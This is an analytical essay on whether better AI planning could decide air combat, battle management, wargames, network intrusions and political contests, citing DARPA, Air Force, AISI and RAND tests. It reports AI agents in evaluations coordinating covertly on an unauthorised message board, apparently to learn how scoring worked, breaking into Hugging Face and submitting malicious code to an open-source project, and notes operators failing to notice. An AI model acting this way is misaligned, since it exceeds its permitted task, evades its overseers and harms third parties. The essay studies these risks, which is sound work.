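The best-known contest between an AI system and a military professional took place in August 2020. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, held the AlphaDogfight tournament, in which eight AI systems flew simulated F-16 fighters. The winner, built by Heron Systems, then fought an experienced F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, who flew in a virtual reality simulator. DARPA (2020) and Johns Hopkins APL, the laboratory that hosted the event, both report that the AI won all five dogfights. Scharre gives the score as 15–0, but the organisers' count is safer.

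The AI had information that a pilot in a real dogfight would not. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), whose Lockheed Martin team came second in the tournament, describe the set-up in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air-to-Air Combat*. The simulator gave each program its opponent's position, speed, orientation and damage, with no sensor error. A pilot has to keep the enemy in sight while turning hard, and judge its speed and direction by eye.

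The result is also weak evidence about planning. Heron's program did well at head-on gun shots, taken while the two aircraft raced towards each other. Scharre notes that pilots are not allowed to take these shots in training because the aircraft could collide, and that one fighter pilot called such precise, split-second shots almost impossible for a human. The program discovered the tactic by itself, but it did so in a simulator, where a collision could not kill anyone, and the tactic depended on superhuman aim.

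The Center for Public Integrity's *machine beats man in air combat simulations* reports that David Honey, DARPA's acting deputy director, said in a speech opening the competition that the tools were ready for weapons designers to use. Getting them to work in the air took several more years. In December 2022, AI programs flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, with safety pilots on board. Ryan Hefron, who managed the DARPA programme, reported no major problems but some differences from the simulated results. DARPA said in 2024 that the team had made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software by September 2023.

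During that September, the X-62A fought practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other while closing at 1,200 miles per hour, or about 1.1 seconds apart. The safety pilots did not have to take over. DARPA did not release a score. The Associated Press reported in May 2024 that some versions of the software were already beating human pilots, but it gave no numbers either. It also reported that engineers fed data from each flight back into the simulator for further training, and chief test pilot Bill Gray told the AP that everything is guesswork until you fly.

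These flights give premise 4 limited support. Engineers moved learned policies from a simulator to a real fighter, and about three years passed between AlphaDogfight and the first real dogfights. But they could test their own aircraft as often as they liked, in a type of combat whose physics they understood well. They could not have used such tests to correct errors about a secret enemy missile.

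Planning matters more in combat beyond visual range, where pilots fire guided missiles at aircraft they cannot see. A pilot must decide how close to fly, when to fire and when to turn away, with only a partial radar picture of what the enemy is doing. In May and June 2025, the aircraft maker Saab and the AI company Helsing tested an AI agent called Centaur on a Gripen E fighter over three flights. Saab reported that Centaur flew the manoeuvres of a long-range engagement itself and signalled to the human pilot when to fire. On the last flight, the target was a real fighter, a Gripen D, and Centaur used the Gripen E's own sensor data. The testers varied the aircraft's starting distance, speed and direction.

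Centaur therefore lacked the perfect information that Heron's program had. Saab published no count of wins and losses against human pilots, so the flights show that the agent could operate in the air but not whether it plans better than a person. Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, DARPA's successor to the dogfighting programme, also aims at combat beyond visual range, with several aircraft on each side. One of its two research areas is building fast and accurate models that represent their own uncertainty and improve with new data, so DARPA evidently regards the gap between simulation and real flight as a main obstacle.

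### The US Air Force's planning experiments

Staff officers have more time than fighter pilots, so tests of AI against them depend less on reflexes. Since 2025, the US Air Force has run experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software developers build planning tools within a week or two, and the Air Force compares the tools with its battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight.

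In the first round, held in Las Vegas in April 2025, battle managers had to decide which actions were possible, permissible and desirable in response to something on the battlefield, such as attacking, rescuing or resupplying it. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), the Air Force's own account, reports that they decided seven times faster on average with the software. The tools also produced three times as many valid solutions, with about as many errors as people made. Every battle manager worked through a scenario without help before facing a similar one with the software, so some of the gain may have come from practice, though practice alone is unlikely to make people seven times faster.

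In the second round, in the summer of 2025, people and software had to choose the best available weapon to use against each target. Major General Robert Claude said that people produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates this as a 400-fold difference in speed. Claude added that not all of the software's plans would have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, his example is choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud, a mistake that an expert could spot but might miss when hurried.

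Henley, in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, is more positive about the same round, rating the software about as accurate as people. The two accounts are compatible if people's plans also contained many errors. Henley also reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. Only 70% of one algorithm's solutions were valid, though a single adjustment would have raised this above 90%. At 70%, someone would have to find and discard about 90 invalid solutions per problem.

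In the third round, in September 2025, teams from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom had to write complete courses of action, the military term for the alternative plans a commander chooses from. The problems included moving aircraft whose base had been damaged and protecting a disabled ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the software was up to 90% faster, and that evaluators judged 97% of the best tool's plans viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met the same standard. Henley also quotes Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, as saying the tools needed less than a minute. That would be at least 95% faster than 19 minutes, so the two speed figures probably refer to different comparisons.

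Ohlund described several limits of the experiment in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave people problems outside their normal training, which for most was in air operations. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Both people and software received about 20 pages of instructions and data on weapons. The people had an hour for the problems, worked under pressure and often forgot or misremembered what they had read. They also had to use unclassified approximations instead of the classified data and networks they knew from their jobs.

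The company whose tool scored 97% had adjusted every spreadsheet and converted the written instructions into a form its software could use. In a war, new reports arrive constantly and in many formats, so someone would have to keep doing this work or automate it. The 97% is also only the best tool's score. Six companies and an Air Force team took part, and Henley gives no figures for the other tools. A tool that comes first in a single test has probably had some luck, so an army that buys it may see it do less well in the next one.

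The greatest limitation is that the evaluators judged plans on paper. Neither account describes an opponent who reacted to the plans, and nobody played them out to see which side won. A valid plan can still be poor against a thinking enemy. If the software always recommends the same approach route in similar conditions, an enemy with a copy of it can prepare an ambush there. Human organisers also had to announce the effects of weather, such as the closure of an airfield, because the simulation could not represent them fully. The test therefore provides little evidence about premise 4, although it suggests that software can handle a large amount of unfamiliar material better than hurried people can.

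Writing courses of action is one of 13 steps that the Air Force lists for producing a plan that units can carry out. If each step took people 19 minutes, the whole process would take a little over four hours. Cutting one step to a minute would save 7% of that time, and cutting three steps to a minute each would save 22%.

In May 2026, the Air Force ran a larger experiment, MASH, which combined the tasks of the first three rounds and passed results from one company's tool to another's. Henley's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint* quotes a captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one assignment and, a week later, completed five or six with the software. The analysis was still under way when DefenseScoop published *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, and Ohlund described only early signs of faster decisions. Another two-week DASH experiment followed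 in July 2026, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* reports that a Space Force officer led a mixed crew, but gives no figures for accuracy.

| Experiment | Task | Reported speed | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Identify possible actions | Decisions seven times faster | Errors on a par with people's |
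| DASH 2, summer 2025 | Match weapons to targets | About 8 seconds against 16 minutes | On a par with people, by the Air Force's account |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Write courses of action | Up to 90% faster | 97% valid for the best tool, 48% for people |
| MASH, May 2026 | All three combined | Five or six assignments in the time of one, by one captain's account | No figures |
| DASH, July 2026 | Recommend actions and write courses of action | No figures | No figures |

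The improvement from the second round to the third may reflect better tools, since several companies took part in both. But the task, the participants and the preparation also changed, so the figures do not form a trend.

### When the commander's goals conflict

The DASH problems included a statement of what the commander wanted. Christopher Denzel, a Marine Corps planner at US Forces Japan, the headquarters for American forces in the country, describes a harder case in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It’s Not* (2026). His team used language models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, to help write the command's campaign plan, which sets out its long-term priorities.

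The models quickly produced clear and consistent drafts. But the headquarters has several jobs, including keeping forces ready, managing the alliance with Japan and carrying out policy. Success is measured differently for each, and every draft organised the work around one job and neglected another. Giving the models new instructions or more data did not fix this. The planners eventually advised the commander to stop looking for a single scheme and accept three separate roles, each with its own mission.

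Denzel concludes that a model cannot find the right priorities in the data because the data does not contain them. Someone with authority has to choose which objective matters most and which risks to accept. He also warns that a tidy, balanced draft can hide that nobody has made that choice.

Self-play can improve value estimates only if someone has defined what counts as winning, and the headquarters had no single definition. A stronger planner might predict the results of each set of priorities more accurately, which would help a commander choose, but the commander would still have to specify which outcome they preferred. This problem matters less in a battle with one clear aim, such as holding a bridge, than in a long campaign with many.

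Denzel's account comes from inside one headquarters and has no control group, so it cannot show whether the drafts made the final plan better or worse. The models did help convince the planners that the command's jobs did not fit into one scheme, because new drafts took so little effort that the planners could try many and see where each one failed. An enemy's staff would face similar conflicts between goals, with or without a model, so the limits Denzel describes need not put the side with the better planner at a disadvantage.

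### Language models in wargames

Unlike DASH, wargames include an opponent who responds. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts discussed the crisis in teams and chose actions, while OpenAI models simulated teams facing the same choices. The two groups agreed on much of the general course but differed significantly in individual actions and in how much violence they treated as appropriate. The size and direction of the differences depended on the model and on whether it first had to write out a discussion between the players.

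These written discussions were poor imitations of the real ones, because the simulated players hardly ever disagreed. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what the models chose. The experiment compared behaviour without measuring who played better, so it is not evidence that either side would win. It is relevant to the simulator gap, because an army that trains a planner against language models playing enemy commanders may be preparing it for opponents who behave unlike real ones.

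The models in that experiment are now several generations old. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had newer ones (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play leaders of rival nuclear powers against each other in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained in games without a time limit but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline. A designer might add or remove a deadline without much thought, so people could also draw the wrong lesson about a real crisis from a simulator in this way. Payne had no human players for comparison, and people too may take more risks in a game than in a real crisis.

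Language models have also had trouble interpreting wargames. In Global 21, Compton and colleagues used them, along with a system from the Air Force Wargaming Institute, to help analyse the game during play. They report that such tools can struggle to tell which player decisions mattered, combine information from different sources and separate important events from noise. A planner that reads reports from a real battle would need to do all of this before comparing plans.

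### The Mindgame tournament

In October 2026, Marine Corps University announced a more direct test, a "Mindgame" tournament in which people will play a wargame against an AI opponent. It is due to run from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027, so there are no results yet. The announcement uses the term "Super Intelligence", but this is the Trump administration's preferred name for artificial intelligence in general (Harper, 2026, *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament*).

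The AI comes from Strategy Robot, a company founded by Tuomas Sandholm, one of Obscuro's two designers. According to the announcement, it uses game theory to generate and compare courses of action, anticipates its opponent's actions and changes its strategy during the game. This approach is closer to Obscuro's than to that of the language-model tools in DASH. The games will take place in Command Professional Edition, a detailed simulation of modern combat.

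MeriTalk's *Marine Corps’ New ‘Fight Club’ Pits Humans Against AI* describes a contest with two scenarios, one a battle between two carrier strike groups (an aircraft carrier and its escorts) and the other involving drone swarms. Marines, other members of the US armed forces, defence civilians and contractors, and allied personnel can apply, with priority for people who already know the software. Each person must play at least five games in each scenario and may play more if enough software licences are available. Between games, a language model will help players review their decisions and look for improvements.

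This could become the best public evidence so far on whether a game-theoretic planner can beat trained people in something like a real battle, with hidden information and many units on each side. It will also test premise 2, because players will have four months and a tool to help them find the AI's weaknesses. If players start to win much more often towards the end, they have probably found some. Niemeijer had only 20 games against Ataraxos, while this group of players could share what they learn.

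The official standings will be a poor measure of the AI's strength. A player's score combines two averages, one from their five best games in each scenario. If the AI wins 80% of its games and each game counts only as a win or a loss, someone who plays 25 games in a scenario can expect to win five, enough for a perfect score in that scenario. To compare the AI with people, the organisers would have to publish the results of every game, along with each player's experience.

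They would also need to say what the AI can see and how fast it can give orders. A program that controls a hundred drones at once may win because a person with a mouse cannot keep up, which would not show that its plans were better. The players probably know the simulation less well than champions know Stratego, so they might lose early on because the software is unfamiliar.

People and the AI will play by the same simulated rules in the tournament, so any error in how Command models a missile or a radar will apply to both. A planner could win every game by relying on such an error and then lose a real battle at sea. To measure this gap between the simulator and reality, the Marine Corps would have to test winning plans from Command in a live exercise, against units whose commanders can do things the software does not allow.

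## AI attackers against people who defend computer networks

The simulator gap should be narrower for attacks on computer networks than for war at sea or in the air, because a simulated office network can run the same operating systems and security software as a real one, while a simulated missile only approximates a real missile. Premise 4 is therefore most likely to hold here, although test networks usually have no people defending them.

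### Why cheap retries matter

An intruder rarely gains control of a company's network in one move. It has to find out which machines exist, get into one, look there for a way to the next, and collect wider permissions as it goes. Most of these steps depend on earlier ones. The intruder also cannot see the whole network, so, as in Stratego, it must plan with hidden information and use some actions only to learn more. But an intruder who guesses wrong often loses only a few seconds, while a Stratego player who attacks the wrong piece can lose a valuable one.

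Easy retries favour the attacker until somebody notices them. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, and each try at a step works half the time. An attacker who can retry without limit will always finish, after about 64 tries on average. Now suppose that every try, successful or not, has a 2% chance of alerting a defender who ends the attack. The attacker then finishes only 28% of the time. If the chance of an alert is 5%, it finishes 4% of the time. The defender can end the attack by noticing any one of dozens of tries, without blocking a particular step.

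After noticing an intruder, defenders can isolate the affected machines, repair the flaw that let it in, or disconnect the network. They can thus change the network during an attack, whereas a chess player cannot remove squares from the board during a game. But these measures can disrupt the organization's work. A hospital that disconnects its network may lose access to its records, and a team that isolates machines at every false alarm will soon frustrate its colleagues.

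### The Last Ones

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, measures this kind of planning on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practice attacks. One of them, The Last Ones, involves a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first exploration to full takeover. AISI estimates in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that a person would need 20 hours to complete it.

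In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, so the seven unfinished attempts averaged about 18. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI allowed each attempt 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, and results were still improving at that limit.

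In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, luck could explain the increase from 3 to 6. But the newer version also finished 3 of 10 attempts at Cooling Tower, a range that no model had completed before.

Neither range had active defenders. The Last Ones also had no defensive software, and a model was not penalized for actions that would set off alarms in a real company. This corresponds to a zero chance of an alert in the example above. The model also started with access to the network. The result shows that a model can carry out a long plan on a weakly protected network, but it is not evidence that the model can beat people who are trying to stop it. AISI likewise said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

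### Zero Energy

AISI then built harder ranges. On 1 December 2026, it published results for the hardest so far, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The attacker's goal was to gain administrative control of the research department's systems. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, unlike in The Last Ones, the designers did not plant a route for the attacker to find.

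Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed, and an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

| Range | Model | Attempts finished |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
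| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The way the models won is good evidence that they planned. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), they formed hypotheses about the network's defences, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned on different machines and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

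Zero Energy did have automated defences, including endpoint protection, which is software on each machine that looks for suspicious activity and can block it. But no security team was watching, and no person or AI system responded to the intrusion, so the models could fail at a step without anyone shutting them out. Zero Energy is a harder test than The Last Ones, but it still doesn't test the models against a live opponent.

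Several other conditions helped the attackers. AISI disabled the models' safeguards against misuse and turned off one Windows security feature that did not work well in the simulation. It also accidentally misconfigured a router, which let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking in from outside, although they still had no login credentials. The network was small and had none of the cloud services that most organisations now rely on. However, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

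Peter Haigh, a senior official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the results were not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

Defenders' best chance may lie in the time an attack takes. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, long enough for a team on duty to notice something. GPT-6 Astra had needed 42.6 hours, so the newer model cut the time available to a defender by almost two-thirds. It also cut the median cost from $429 to $168, so $10,000 pays for about 60 runs. An AI agent that starts with very little could hardly buy a fighter aircraft, but it might be able to pay for a network attack, so the shortage of resources discussed under premise 3 matters less here than in physical combat.

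Other 2026 tests suggest that this ability is recent. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of open test networks from June, found that AI systems could complete a fair share of realistic attack tasks but were "not yet reliable end-to-end attackers". That finding predates both Astra models.

### Comparisons with human attackers

AISI estimated that people would take 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, so the test did not directly compare models with a human team. On a separate collection of shorter tasks, AISI timed human experts on more than a third and estimated the rest. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six longest tasks, each of which should take an expert at least eight hours. These tasks test skills such as taking a program apart to see how it works, but they do not require an attacker to cross a whole network.

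The research organisation RAND provides a more direct comparison. In an earlier study, its researchers gave people up to eight hours and help from the best chatbots of August 2025 to solve a set of hacking challenges. The participants ranged from novices to technical users, some with a background in cybersecurity, and they almost never solved the harder challenges. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) then tested Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's models use a computer, on the same challenges. The models solved each one in less than an hour, for under $20 in total, while a person did little more than restart stalled processes.

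The models clearly outperformed people with modest skills. The comparison does not extend to professional attack teams. It also mixes two changes, because the newer models were more capable and could act on the computer themselves instead of giving advice. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that useful tests now need defenders who can detect and counter an attack. They add that such tests cost much more to build and that the results will depend on the defenders' skill.

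### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Real incidents involve defenders, but the conditions are uncontrolled. OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in an attack that OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) dates to 11–13 July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that their main aim was to understand how the evaluation was scored.

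This is stronger evidence on premise 4 than results from any cyber range, because the agents' skills carried over from a test environment to a real company's network, with all the clutter that a range leaves out.

Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* claims that Hugging Face detected the intruders "almost instantly" with the help of its own AI agents, but this is a commentator's description, not a measured time. Even if it is right, the attack's dates span three days, so detection did not necessarily stop it at once. OpenAI almost certainly did not end the attack deliberately, because it did not trace the intrusion to its own agents until 20 July, a week after the attack and four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it. Either the defenders shut the agents out or the agents stopped by themselves. The victim apparently noticed the attack well before the company running the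 attackers did, which is a problem for any safeguard that relies on the operator to monitor its agents.

It is hard to tell from the incident how much planning mattered. Seven hundred agents can try many routes at once, so one may succeed even if none has an especially good plan. The agents also shared messages, and pooling discoveries can improve a plan as well as save time. To separate these effects, someone would have to repeat the attack with a single agent and the same total computing power.

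The number of attackers matters in this field because skilled people are scarce. Just Security cites Jon Bateman's analysis that Russian cyber operations against Ukraine became much less sophisticated within weeks of the 2022 invasion, as the attackers used up what they had prepared. Highly autonomous agents could ease this shortage, since one deployment might do the work of an entire organisation. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, likewise expects AI to raise the strategic potential of cyber operations mainly by making up for the lack of experts. On this view, an attacker would gain a lot from AI even if each agent planned no better than an ordinary professional.

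### The maintainer who refused

AISI disclosed an incident of its own in August 2026. It had given agents internet access during a cyber evaluation because a real attacker would have it. The agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). In one case, an agent submitted malicious code to an open-source project, but the maintainer who reviews proposed changes rejected it.

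Ordinary review was enough to block this route because the plan needed the maintainer's approval, which the agent could not give itself. The agent could write code faster than the maintainer could read it, but that did not help it get approval, and the maintainer would already have been suspicious of a second attempt.

One refusal is weak evidence about maintainers in general, though, partly because the attempts that someone spots are the most likely to become public. Even if 99% of maintainers would reject such an offer, an attacker who approached 1,000 projects could expect about ten to accept. Persistence therefore works against a large population even though it fails against an alert individual, whatever the quality of the plan.

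The incident fits an argument by the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer. In *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict* (2026), he expects AI to help defenders more than attackers because it is good at detection and poor at deception. *Deception and Detection*, an article in *International Security*, argues that cyber attacks depend on creative deception. Zero Energy weakens part of this case, because the models were creative enough to find routes that nobody had planted. But they had no security team to deceive, so the central claim remains untested there.

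AISI paused its riskiest evaluations after the incident. By 1 October it had tightened control of internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs evaluations, and it was able to resume most of the work.

### Who gains over time

RAND's January 2026 study of AI and warfare concludes that AI could favour defence in the long run, even though an attacker needs only one way in and defenders have to protect everything. Homeland Security Newswire explains that defenders currently struggle with the scale and speed of their task, and that AI could help with both. RAND still expects attackers always to retain some ability to break in.

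Defenders would gain the most from removing flaws before anyone uses the software, according to ScienceBlog. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and an attacker has a 5% chance of finding each one. The attacker then has a more than 99% chance of finding at least one. If the developers use AI to remove half of the flaws, this falls only to 92%. If they remove 95, it falls to 23%. Developers therefore have to find nearly all of the flaws to reduce the risk substantially. KataGo's developers faced a similar problem when they repaired one weakness and attackers found another. Software developers have an advantage because they can search the code itself with the same models an attacker would use. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a trial of this approach on AISI's own systems.

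Defensive AI also gives attackers a new target. An intruder who takes over the program that monitors a network could use its permissions to go almost anywhere on the network. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks defenders could gain more from AI than attackers because they can slow and obstruct intruders, but it calls this advantage "far from guaranteed".

The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) predicts that attackers will benefit first, because AI shortens the stages of an attack and lowers the skill needed to exploit complicated flaws. In Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*, co-author Paul England says the main task is to shorten the interval before better defences arrive. Restricting access to the most capable models can give defenders only a little extra time. AISI estimates that models anyone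 can download trail the best by four to seven months on its cyber tests, down from six to ten months in 2025. Haigh expects downloadable models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027.

Many organisations cannot fix security flaws quickly. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) calls them "trailing-edge organizations", which depend on old software, have too few security staff and struggle to follow good practice. A developer may repair a flaw within a day, but a company that takes a year to install the repair remains exposed until then. RAND's *Hardening Critical Infrastructure Software in an Era of Rapid AI Advancement* (2026) raises the same concern about the ageing software behind essential services. It proposes that experts meet in cycles of four to six weeks to work out how operators can use AI to check their systems. Sperisen and colleagues also saw one AI model build on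 a break-in that a different model had left behind, so an incomplete clean-up can make the next attack easier.

This unevenness helps an attacker more when it doesn't need a particular target. Suppose that a planner can break into 5% of company networks. An AI agent that is gathering money or computers, and will take them from anyone, can attack 1,000 networks and expect to break into about 50. A state at war that must disable one particular network, such as a rival army's, has a 5% chance, and probably less, because that network is likely to have better defenders than most.

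The NCSC advises the weakest defenders to patch flaws within hours, watch for intruders continuously, rehearse isolation and recovery, and take machines off the internet if nobody can scan, patch or monitor them. Help Net Security reports that until an organisation replaces or disconnects such a machine, it should assume someone may already have broken in.

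## When better planning decides a war or a political contest

An attacker usually wants to do more than win one battle or break into one network. Premise 5 is that winning engagements wins the larger contest. Whether that is true depends partly on how the engagements combine.

Suppose a side has an 85% chance of winning each engagement, independently of the others. If it needs to win three out of five, it succeeds 97% of the time. If its plan needs ten wins in a row, it succeeds only 20% of the time. An evenly matched side would have a 50% chance of winning three out of five and a 0.1% chance of winning ten in a row. The edge makes the ten-step plan about 200 times more likely to work, but the plan will still probably fail.

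A good planner looks for a campaign that can succeed despite some failures. If the planner can retry each failed step once, the ten-step plan works 80% of the time. If ten separate routes lead to the goal and any one is enough, the chance of success is 89% even when each route works only 20% of the time.

Real engagements are rarely independent. In the extreme case, every failure has the same cause, such as a blind spot that the enemy has a 15% chance of knowing about. The side then wins every engagement or loses every one, so its chance of success is 85% in both the best-of-five contest and the ten-step plan. Compared with independent engagements, a shared weakness makes the contest riskier and the plan safer.

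### Four obstacles to decisive victory

The political scientist Alex Weisiger expects advanced AI to bring real military gains but few decisive victories, partly because opponents learn to be unpredictable. How well this protects them depends on their resources. Suppose an attacker must choose one of ten river crossings and gets through only if it is unguarded. If the defender has enough troops for five crossings and picks them at random, even a perfect attacker gets through half the time. With troops for nine crossings, the defender stops 90% of attacks, and with troops for one, only 10%. Randomising makes prediction useless to the attacker, but it can't make up for missing troops. Weisiger's claim that a perfect intelligence would still lose a significant portion of the time therefore holds for fairly even contests but not for very uneven ones.

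The next obstacle Weisiger describes is the prepared defence. Modern firepower destroys forces that gather in one place, so defenders spread out, hide and give up ground to gain time. He accepts that a system able to simulate a battle accurately could find the way through such a defence with the fewest losses, but thinks the losses would still be heavy. This is a good argument against easy victories if the defenders have prepared in the right place, but a planner might mislead them about where the attack will come.

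Nuclear weapons are harder to overcome. Weisiger points out that hiding them is easier than finding them, that launching them is easier than stopping them, and that one successful launch could do intolerable damage. Nearly every step of a disarming strike must therefore succeed. If an attack has a 99% chance of destroying each of a country's 100 launchers, it has only a 37% chance of destroying them all. Even at 99.9%, at least one launcher survives about one time in ten. A small arsenal gives less protection, since an attack that is 99% effective against each of ten launchers destroys them all 90% of the time. Weisiger also assumes that leaders are rational enough not to take such a risk.

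The last obstacle is political. The United States failed to impose the governments it wanted in Afghanistan and Iraq, and Weisiger says this was not for lack of military power. He expects AI to worsen this problem in one respect, because people who suspect that a message is an enemy's AI propaganda may resist more stubbornly. The political obstacle is the most serious objection to premise 5 because it applies even to a planner that wins every battle. But some aims need little cooperation from the losing side's population. The coalition in the 1991 Gulf War wanted Iraq's army out of Kuwait, and winning the battles was enough.

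### Planning years ahead

Barak and Edelman (2022) argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that AI will surpass people in many technical fields, but that its advantage will shrink as plans reach further into the future. They compare this with weather forecasting. A complicated model easily beats a simple one a few days ahead, but far enough ahead neither does better than the seasonal average. If the same is true of politics and business, a brilliant strategist with a ten-year plan has little advantage over an ordinary one.

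Barak and Edelman support this with cognitive test scores from the Swedish army's entrance examinations. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the average, and doctors about 1.2, although the executives earned three times as much. They argue that if leading a large firm mainly required processing information quickly, executives would come from the top 0.1%. This is weak evidence about AI, because the scores show who gets the job, which also depends on ambition and connections, and they don't cover a system far outside the human range. A commenter on the essay also objected that an AI system needs to find only one long-range strategy that gives it a large advantage.

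Barak and Edelman also think it is wrong to compare an AI system that has long-range plans with unaided people, because the people it faced would have AI tools of their own, such as programs that design proteins or find software flaws. People can judge what these tools produce without trusting them with a long-term strategy. Their own footnote gives a reason for doubt, though. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a person and a chess program could consistently beat programs playing alone. No major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the person no longer adds anything. Barak and Edelman consider a chess game a short-term task, so they could reply that people will remain useful in longer-term ones.

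Their argument about training has held up less well. A system rewarded only at the end of a long plan learns little, because most attempts fail before then. If each step has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end, only 0.5% of attempts at a 50-step plan reach the reward. In 2022, learning from rewards had had little success outside games. Since then, developers have trained language models this way, and METR now estimates that the best of them can do tasks that take people 16 hours or more, which is much longer than a chess move but still much shorter than a war.

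A planner might not need to forecast years ahead. Suppose two sides compete once a week for 51 weeks, and whoever wins more weeks wins the year. A side with a 55% chance of winning each week wins the year 76% of the time, and with a 60% chance it wins 93% of the time. Good forecasts for the coming week would therefore be enough, as long as each week's gains last and the opponent doesn't catch up. Long-range unpredictability limits elaborate schemes more than it limits a planner that keeps revising its plan.

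Missing information limits planning in both wars and political contests. Brenner (2026) writes in *Myth of the AI Oracle* that during the Cuban missile crisis, the United States went 38 days without flying its U-2 planes over Cuba. Without photographs, CIA analysts wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union had not put offensive missiles there, because it had never done anything like that before. Brenner, a former head of US counterintelligence policy, thinks a system trained only on the past would tend to make the same mistake. He adds that political forecasts differ from weather forecasts because governments react to one another, whereas carrying an umbrella does not affect the rain. A planner such as AlphaZero can handle an opponent who reacts, but it knows every legal reply, whereas nobody has a complete list of possible replies in politics.

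### Forecasting and persuasion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that trained people are already close to the ceiling in some skills, such as forecasting political events and persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right, an AI system would gain little in a political contest from being better at chess-like reasoning.

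A later experiment counts against part of this claim. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026), a preprint from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. So persuasion in general does not have a ceiling at the level of trained professionals. However, donors may be glad they gave, and success with them does not show that AI could persuade an officer to surrender a base, which is much closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind.

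Even a threefold advantage in persuasion decides only close contests. Suppose a party is behind by 49% to 51%. If its canvassers win over 1% of the other party's voters, it finishes on 49.5% and loses, but if AI canvassers win over 3%, it finishes on 50.5% and wins. If the party starts behind by 48% to 52%, the same improvement takes it only to 49.6%. The other party can also buy AI canvassers, which would cancel out most of the gains.

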